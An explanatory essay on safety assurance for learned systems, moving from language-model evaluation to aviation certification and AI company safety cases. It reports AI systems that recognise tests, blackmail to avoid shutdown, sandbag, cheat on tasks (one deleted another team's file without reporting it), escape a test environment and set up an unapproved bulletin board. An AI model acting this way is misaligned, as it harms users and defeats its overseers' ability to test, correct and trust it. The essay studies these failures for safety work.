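Ordinary software can behave differently under test, for example when coverage probes change its timing. A language model can also infer from a task's content that it is probably being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated.

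If a model can recognise tests, an assessor cannot assume that its test results carry over to real use, although it may behave the same way in both. For example, if a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero, and more tests of the same kind will make the assessor more confident in that wrong figure.

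OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model reasons, in the text it writes before answering, about how it will be graded or rewarded. A count of these cases is incomplete evidence of how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication to expand on these limits. In the revised card, OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

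### Training on cases like the test

Developers can unintentionally make a test less informative by using it to fix the model. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, not to do this. The paper measured the model's behaviour in three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model had chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

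| Extra training | Average misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resists | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| A set of these almost three times as large | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but they performed differently in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. The model trained to give advice did better, even though its training data looked much less like the honeypots and was about one twenty-eighth the size.

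Anthropic had used the first approach on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from its training data it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Closing a coverage gap with a test written from the code has the same effect in ordinary software. In both cases, an assessor needs to know how the developers improved the score. A test they kept out of training is better evidence than one they used in it, but it still covers only the situations somebody thought of. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues state that this does not guarantee safety in other scenarios.

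### Reading a published cheating rate

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. The lowest score was 0.8 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Faisal reports that the highest was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

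Gray Swan writes the scenarios itself and keeps them private, so developers are less likely to have trained on them, which is the problem Kutasov and colleagues describe. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is also too large to be luck, so a company choosing an agent for similar work has good reason to prefer the first model.

Smaller gaps between scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent, but that score is also uncertain, so the two models might switch order if Gray Swan repeated the test.

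An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A score of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheats in 0.8 percent of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembles that scenario would see cheating in one run out of five.

The 0.8 percent score does not estimate how often the model cheats in service, because the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do. Real tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. The score also counts every run with cheating equally, whether the model took a trivial shortcut or destroyed a file.

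Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Faisal cites some support from Anthropic, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. A high score is therefore a reason for concern well beyond the 25 scenarios. A low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because one that seldom cheats on office tasks could still do something much worse once in a million uses.

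### Searching for a planted objective

Engineers can read the code of ordinary software when testing cannot show whether it has extra functions. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to examine its internal activity and training data. Researchers study the activity to find out what it represents, which neuron coverage does not measure.

One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it accordingly, for example as "flattery" or "computer code". They can then check which features are active when the model does something odd. The labels are interpretations, and the features only approximately reproduce the original activity.

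In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods can find a hidden objective. They first trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, whatever users wanted.

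Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model.

| Teams | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | All three found the hidden objective |
| One | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but the second row has only one team, so differences in skill or luck could also explain it. The planted objective may also have been easier to find than one a model picks up by accident, because the training data contained documents that explicitly described the flaws. An accidental objective might have no such documents.

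*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later contest in which auditors could not reliably distinguish ordinary models from those that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability in a test.

### How much a clean audit is worth

Planting an objective and asking auditors to find it is a form of fault injection, and it gives a rough idea of how much to trust them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective. If auditors would find such an objective 75 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance to

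(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7 percent.

This reduction is useful, and the audit did not depend on anyone guessing the right test question in advance. A successful audit is even more valuable because developers can investigate the cause of the behaviour before they release the model.

The 75 percent detection rate is very uncertain. Three successes by three teams with full access are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as low as 37 percent. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the 10 percent estimate only to about 6.5 percent. Auditors would need to succeed on many different planted objectives before an assessor could rely on a higher detection rate, and that rate would apply only to objectives like the planted ones. For hidden behaviour that auditors cannot tell apart from normal behaviour, as in the sandbagging contest, a clean audit would leave the estimate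 close to 10 percent.

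## Deciding what a safety argument for a learned system may claim

Every test and audit leaves some behaviour unexamined, so an assessor who insisted on complete evidence would never approve a learned component. The practical alternative is to narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. "This network finds runways" is too broad a claim for any set of test images to support. Engineers have a better chance of showing that one version of the network, on one model of computer, misses at most one runway in 1,000 in daylight and light rain while a pilot flies the approach.

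Developers present safety claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They have to explain why the test results support the claim, rather than just list them as they could in a test report, and this gives the assessor specific reasoning to challenge.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct that explanation and found little of it in DO-178C. In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to look for a shorter basis for approval. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the three properties that resulted, which are meant to justify approving any software, hardware or system for use on an aircraft.

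| Property | What has to be true | Spoiler fault that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written record of the intended behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what the stakeholders want | The requirement keeps the spoilers shut in a crosswind landing |
| Correctness | The product behaves as recorded in all foreseeable operating conditions | The programmer typed "or" instead of "and" |
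| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the recorded behaviour does not require has "no unacceptable impact" | A leftover routine deploys the spoilers when a maintenance message arrives |

Innocuity requires engineers to show that any unintended behaviour has acceptable effects, not that no such behaviour exists. Effects are acceptable if they don't compromise the safety assessment, the analysis in which engineers identify failure conditions and check the system against its safety targets. A leftover routine that lights an unused lamp would be acceptable, and so would one that commands the spoilers to deploy, if separate hardware always blocked that command. Engineers can sometimes limit a behaviour's effects even when they can't list its causes.

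Holloway's wording suits code written by people, where an engineer can point to the part that nobody required. In a neural network, the same weights produce the intended and unintended behaviour. The safety argument therefore has to be about the network's outputs, and show that the rest of the system keeps the consequences acceptable whatever those outputs are.

That argument can be no stronger than the safety assessment, which is assumed to be sound when the three properties are applied. If the assessment misses a hazard, nobody will check whether leftover behaviour can cause it. Developers may also assume, without having to justify it, that the stakeholders know enough to express what they want. The 737 MAX shows how much can go wrong with that assumption.

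Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. It is also hard to know whether a product has them. The working group first tried to write general criteria for judging whether it does. European case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in those criteria, and the group turned to requiring an explicit argument for each product.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) wrote such arguments in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line using images from cameras on the nose and both wings. The researchers had already tried the method on a level D system and treated this one as level A to make the exercise harder. One of their requirements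 applies to the flight management system that receives the estimates, which fits the idea of limiting the effects of a wrong output. They call the results promising and say the method needs further work. The FAA sponsored the study but has not adopted it as policy.

### A short safety case for a sign detector

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a more modest system. A network detects "No Entry" signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew when they approach one. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are still looking for signs themselves. The safety analysis allows missed signs to cause this failure on four flights in 10,000. Since an average flight passes two of these signs, the network may miss one sign in 5,000.

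By the zero-failure bound, 15,000 independent encounters without a miss would support that rate at 95 percent confidence. A hypothetical safety case could then look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight and dry weather, at taxi speeds up to 30 knots, version 1 of the system misses at most one sign in 5,000 |
| Evidence | 15,000 recorded encounters with signs in those conditions, with no missed warning |
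| Strongest doubt | The aircraft passed the same 600 signs again and again |

The doubt matters because a network that can read a particular sign once can probably read it again. The 15,000 encounters may therefore provide little more evidence about new signs than 600 encounters would, one for each sign. That would support a rate of only one in 200, and even this assumes that the 600 signs are a random sample.

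The assessor does not have to reject the system. The claim could cover only the 600 signs, which might be enough for an airline that always flies between the same few airports, as long as nobody repaints or replaces the signs. For use elsewhere, the assessor could accept one in 200 if the safety assessment allows it, or ask for recordings of many more signs, but more recordings of the same 600 would not help.

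A developer might prefer to test single images, which are much cheaper to collect. Pai's method derives a limit on how often the network may miss a sign in one image, given that the system examines 12 images before deciding. Suppose it warns the crew if it finds the sign in at least eight of them. If the network misses the sign in one image out of 20, and the misses are independent, the chance of five or more misses is

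Σ C(12, *j*) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95¹²⁻ʲ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴,

where the sum runs from *j* = 5 to 12. This is just inside the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so a rather mediocre network would seem to be good enough.

But the 12 images are unlikely to be independent. In Pai's example, the camera has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot takes to react and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. If the paint is so faded that the network misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the others too. In the worst case, the network detects the sign in either all 12 images or none, and the system misses one sign in 20, which is 250 times its budget.

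### EASA's learning assurance

Regulators must decide which evidence to require for such arguments. EASA's answer is learning assurance, planned work meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise its objectives, which come mainly from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI.

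| Subject | What developers have to do |
|---|---|
| Data | Set requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and check the data against them |
| Generalisation | Give a numerical bound on how well performance carries over to new inputs |
| Robustness | Show that the model copes with noise, small changes to its inputs and adverse conditions |
| Installation | Show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it |

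In Issue 2, dated March 2024, EASA listed the absence of "unintended behaviour" as one of the main challenges and warned that the guidance was not yet definitive. Proposed Issue 3, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. Issue 2 still matters because EASA chose it as the basis for its rulemaking, according to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

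A bound on generalisation limits only the average error, so a network could satisfy it and still fail every time the runway is wet at dusk. An assessor also needs results for each part of the operational design domain.

Issue 2 also has an objective that requires developers to deactivate the functions of a bought-in model that they do not use. DO-178C treats deactivated code similarly, but a network has no branch of code to switch off. If a company buys a model that recognises 1,000 kinds of object and needs only ten, it can discard the other 990 outputs, but the weights that produced them remain and may still influence the ten. Discarding the outputs is therefore stronger evidence that the unused functions can't directly affect the aircraft than that they have been removed from the model.

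### The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules, and it focuses more on the finished model than on the process that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that in meetings with industry, the FAA described characteristics that applicants should set requirements for and then measure, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

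In the same meetings, the FAA used "intended behavior" for a model's output inside its operational design domain and "unintended behavior" for its output outside it. One practical advantage is that engineers can often check whether an input lies inside a stated domain. But this usage classifies behaviour very differently from a definition based on what stakeholders intended, as hypothetical examples from the sign detector show.

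| Behaviour | Inside the domain? | Under the FAA's definition | Did stakeholders intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a sign correctly in snow, although the domain excludes snow | No | Unintended | No, but it does no harm |
| Misses any sign with a small white sticker on it | Yes | Intended behaviour, with an error | No |
| Ignores temporary signs, because people left them unlabelled in the training data | Yes | Intended behaviour | No |

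The FAA would take the sticker into account, since a missed sign adds to the expected error. But if only one sign in 100,000 has a sticker, stickers add almost nothing to that error, even though someone who wanted an aircraft to miss a sign could still put a sticker on it.

The unlabelled temporary signs are a harder problem. The FAA treats the data as the definition of intended behaviour, so a model that reproduces a labelling mistake has no measurable error. The spoiler requirement posed the same problem, but there the mistake was in a written sentence instead of the data.

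An assessor has good reason to want evidence about the process as well as tests of the finished model, because each can reveal faults that the other misses. In the backdoor experiment by Usman and colleagues, somebody who inspected the training data could have noticed the white squares, which tests on ordinary images did not reveal. Tests of the finished model can reveal errors introduced when engineers converted it for the aircraft's computer.

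### What regulators have approved or drafted

The best-documented American precedent is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computation. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial. It is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its design domain, and its training data and process. The two then agreed on how Collins could show that the function met the rules, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper, the document it uses for novel certification questions. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, think this shows that existing processes can accommodate a neural network.

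That is fair for level D, but most of the hard questions do not arise in this case. The network has a narrow task, a wrong recommendation has minor consequences, and engineers can presumably compare its output with the original algorithm's on as many inputs as they like. A network that recognises signs in photographs has no such algorithm to serve as its oracle.

SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write an international standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, which is still in draft. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to level C and below, and to models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish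 in June 2026.

It missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in mid-2027. Publication may not bring the regulators into agreement, because the FAA has objected to the draft's emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the finished model. The committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B, and EASA has said it will not initially accept learned components at those levels.

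EASA's own rules are also unfinished. The agency published a first proposal in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comment closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation.

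ISO/PAS 8800:2024 complements the car industry's older standards for vehicle electronics. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), an information report with no mandatory requirements, describes the ISO document as covering safety over the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment.

### Limiting what the component may do

Developers can make a claim easier to support by giving the component less authority. Pai analyses only the warning from his braking system, although the system could also apply the brakes itself. Because the pilot is the main safeguard, the network's target is far looser than it would be if the network alone had to stop the aircraft.

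EASA similarly told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, with safety impact as a further criterion. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can decide and act under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention.

This kind of argument assumes that people will behave with the system as they did without it. A crew that has received a correct warning at every sign for two years may look for signs less carefully, and might then miss one when the warning fails. EASA (2026) told other aviation authorities that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough. A safety case that relies on the pilot therefore needs evidence about pilots who have used the system for some time.

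### Monitors that run alongside the component

Safety Nets can correct a collision-avoidance network in advance because engineers have a table of the right answers. They have no such table for a network that reads camera images, so they have to catch its errors in service. A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and, if something looks wrong, hands control to a fallback, such as a simpler program or the pilot. The FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this approach and plans for what the system should do afterwards, and calls for new standards specifically for AI.

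One kind of monitor may compare each image with the training data and reject any that differ too much from it, which helps with inputs outside the design domain. Another may test whether an output is physically possible. For example, an aircraft on a runway cannot move ten metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a position estimate that jumps that far must be wrong. Neither monitor would detect a network that steadily reports a plausible but false position from familiar-looking images.

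Suppose a component makes errors at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and its monitor misses one error in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives an undetected error rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is correct only if the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the errors the component actually makes. To confirm that directly at 95 percent confidence, engineers would need to watch the monitor catch 3,000 real errors without a miss, which would take 30 million hours at 10⁻⁴ errors per hour.

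Engineers therefore usually test the monitor on injected errors and assume that its misses are independent of whatever causes the real ones. The evidence from redundant programs gives little reason to expect this. Low sun on a wet runway could confuse the network and also blind a monitor that uses the same camera. If only 1 percent of the network's errors happen in such glare, and the monitor misses all of those, the rate becomes

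10⁻⁴ × (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is 11 times the original estimate. The monitor still removes almost 99 percent of the errors, so it is well worth having, but it does not support a claim of 10⁻⁷.

Engineers can reduce the dependence by giving the monitor a different source of information, such as satellite positioning instead of a second camera. They can also make the monitor so simple that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two-channel systems then applies without assuming that failures are independent. But a monitor without faults has to catch every dangerous error, which is realistic only where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a monitor can easily check whether an aircraft can reach a recommended altitude, but to check that a photograph contains no sign, it would have to solve the original problem of detecting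 signs.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it raises one every 100 hours and the component errs every 10,000 hours, the crew will get about 100 false alarms for each real error and may stop taking the alarms seriously. The fallback also has to be safe whenever the monitor might trigger it. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one about to touch down needs a pilot or another system ready to take over at once.

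### Safety cases at AI companies

AI companies have begun to adopt the method. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases for its models. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Earlier that autumn, the company had paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

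The reasoning behind safety cases also applies outside aviation. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists five common misconceptions about the Overarching Properties, one of which is that they apply only to aviation. A company that has to write down its claim and the strongest doubt about it may well find that the evidence is weaker than its staff thought.

Several objections concern the basis for the argument. An argument for innocuity depends on a list of failure conditions. Aviation has spent decades compiling one, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. Before OpenAI's agents set up an unapproved bulletin board, a safety case would probably not have mentioned that possibility. Test results are also weaker evidence for a model than for an altitude adviser, because a model may recognise when it is being tested and an altitude adviser cannot.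 An aircraft component may stay unchanged for years, while AI companies often replace a model within months, so an argument about one version may be out of date before anyone has checked it thoroughly.

Another objection is that companies write these arguments about their own products. In 2006 a fuel leak caused a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. Because the Nimrod had flown for decades, many of the people involved had assumed from the start that it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. An aircraft builder has to convince a certifier outside the company. A review inside an AI company has much less independence, and the reviewers may be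 under pressure to let a release go ahead.

The most defensible claims about a general-purpose model are probably about its surroundings. OpenAI states that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Outsiders could test both statements without understanding the model or predicting what it will do. Like innocuity, this argument relies on limits to the system's effects, and it has the same weakness if somebody has overlooked a way past those limits. OpenAI's agents had already escaped an isolated test environment in July.

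Such limits also become harder to keep as a model nears release, because customers want agents that can use the internet, read their email and change their files. A safety case based on isolation may be sound for a model in research but provide almost no evidence that the same model is safe once customers are using it.
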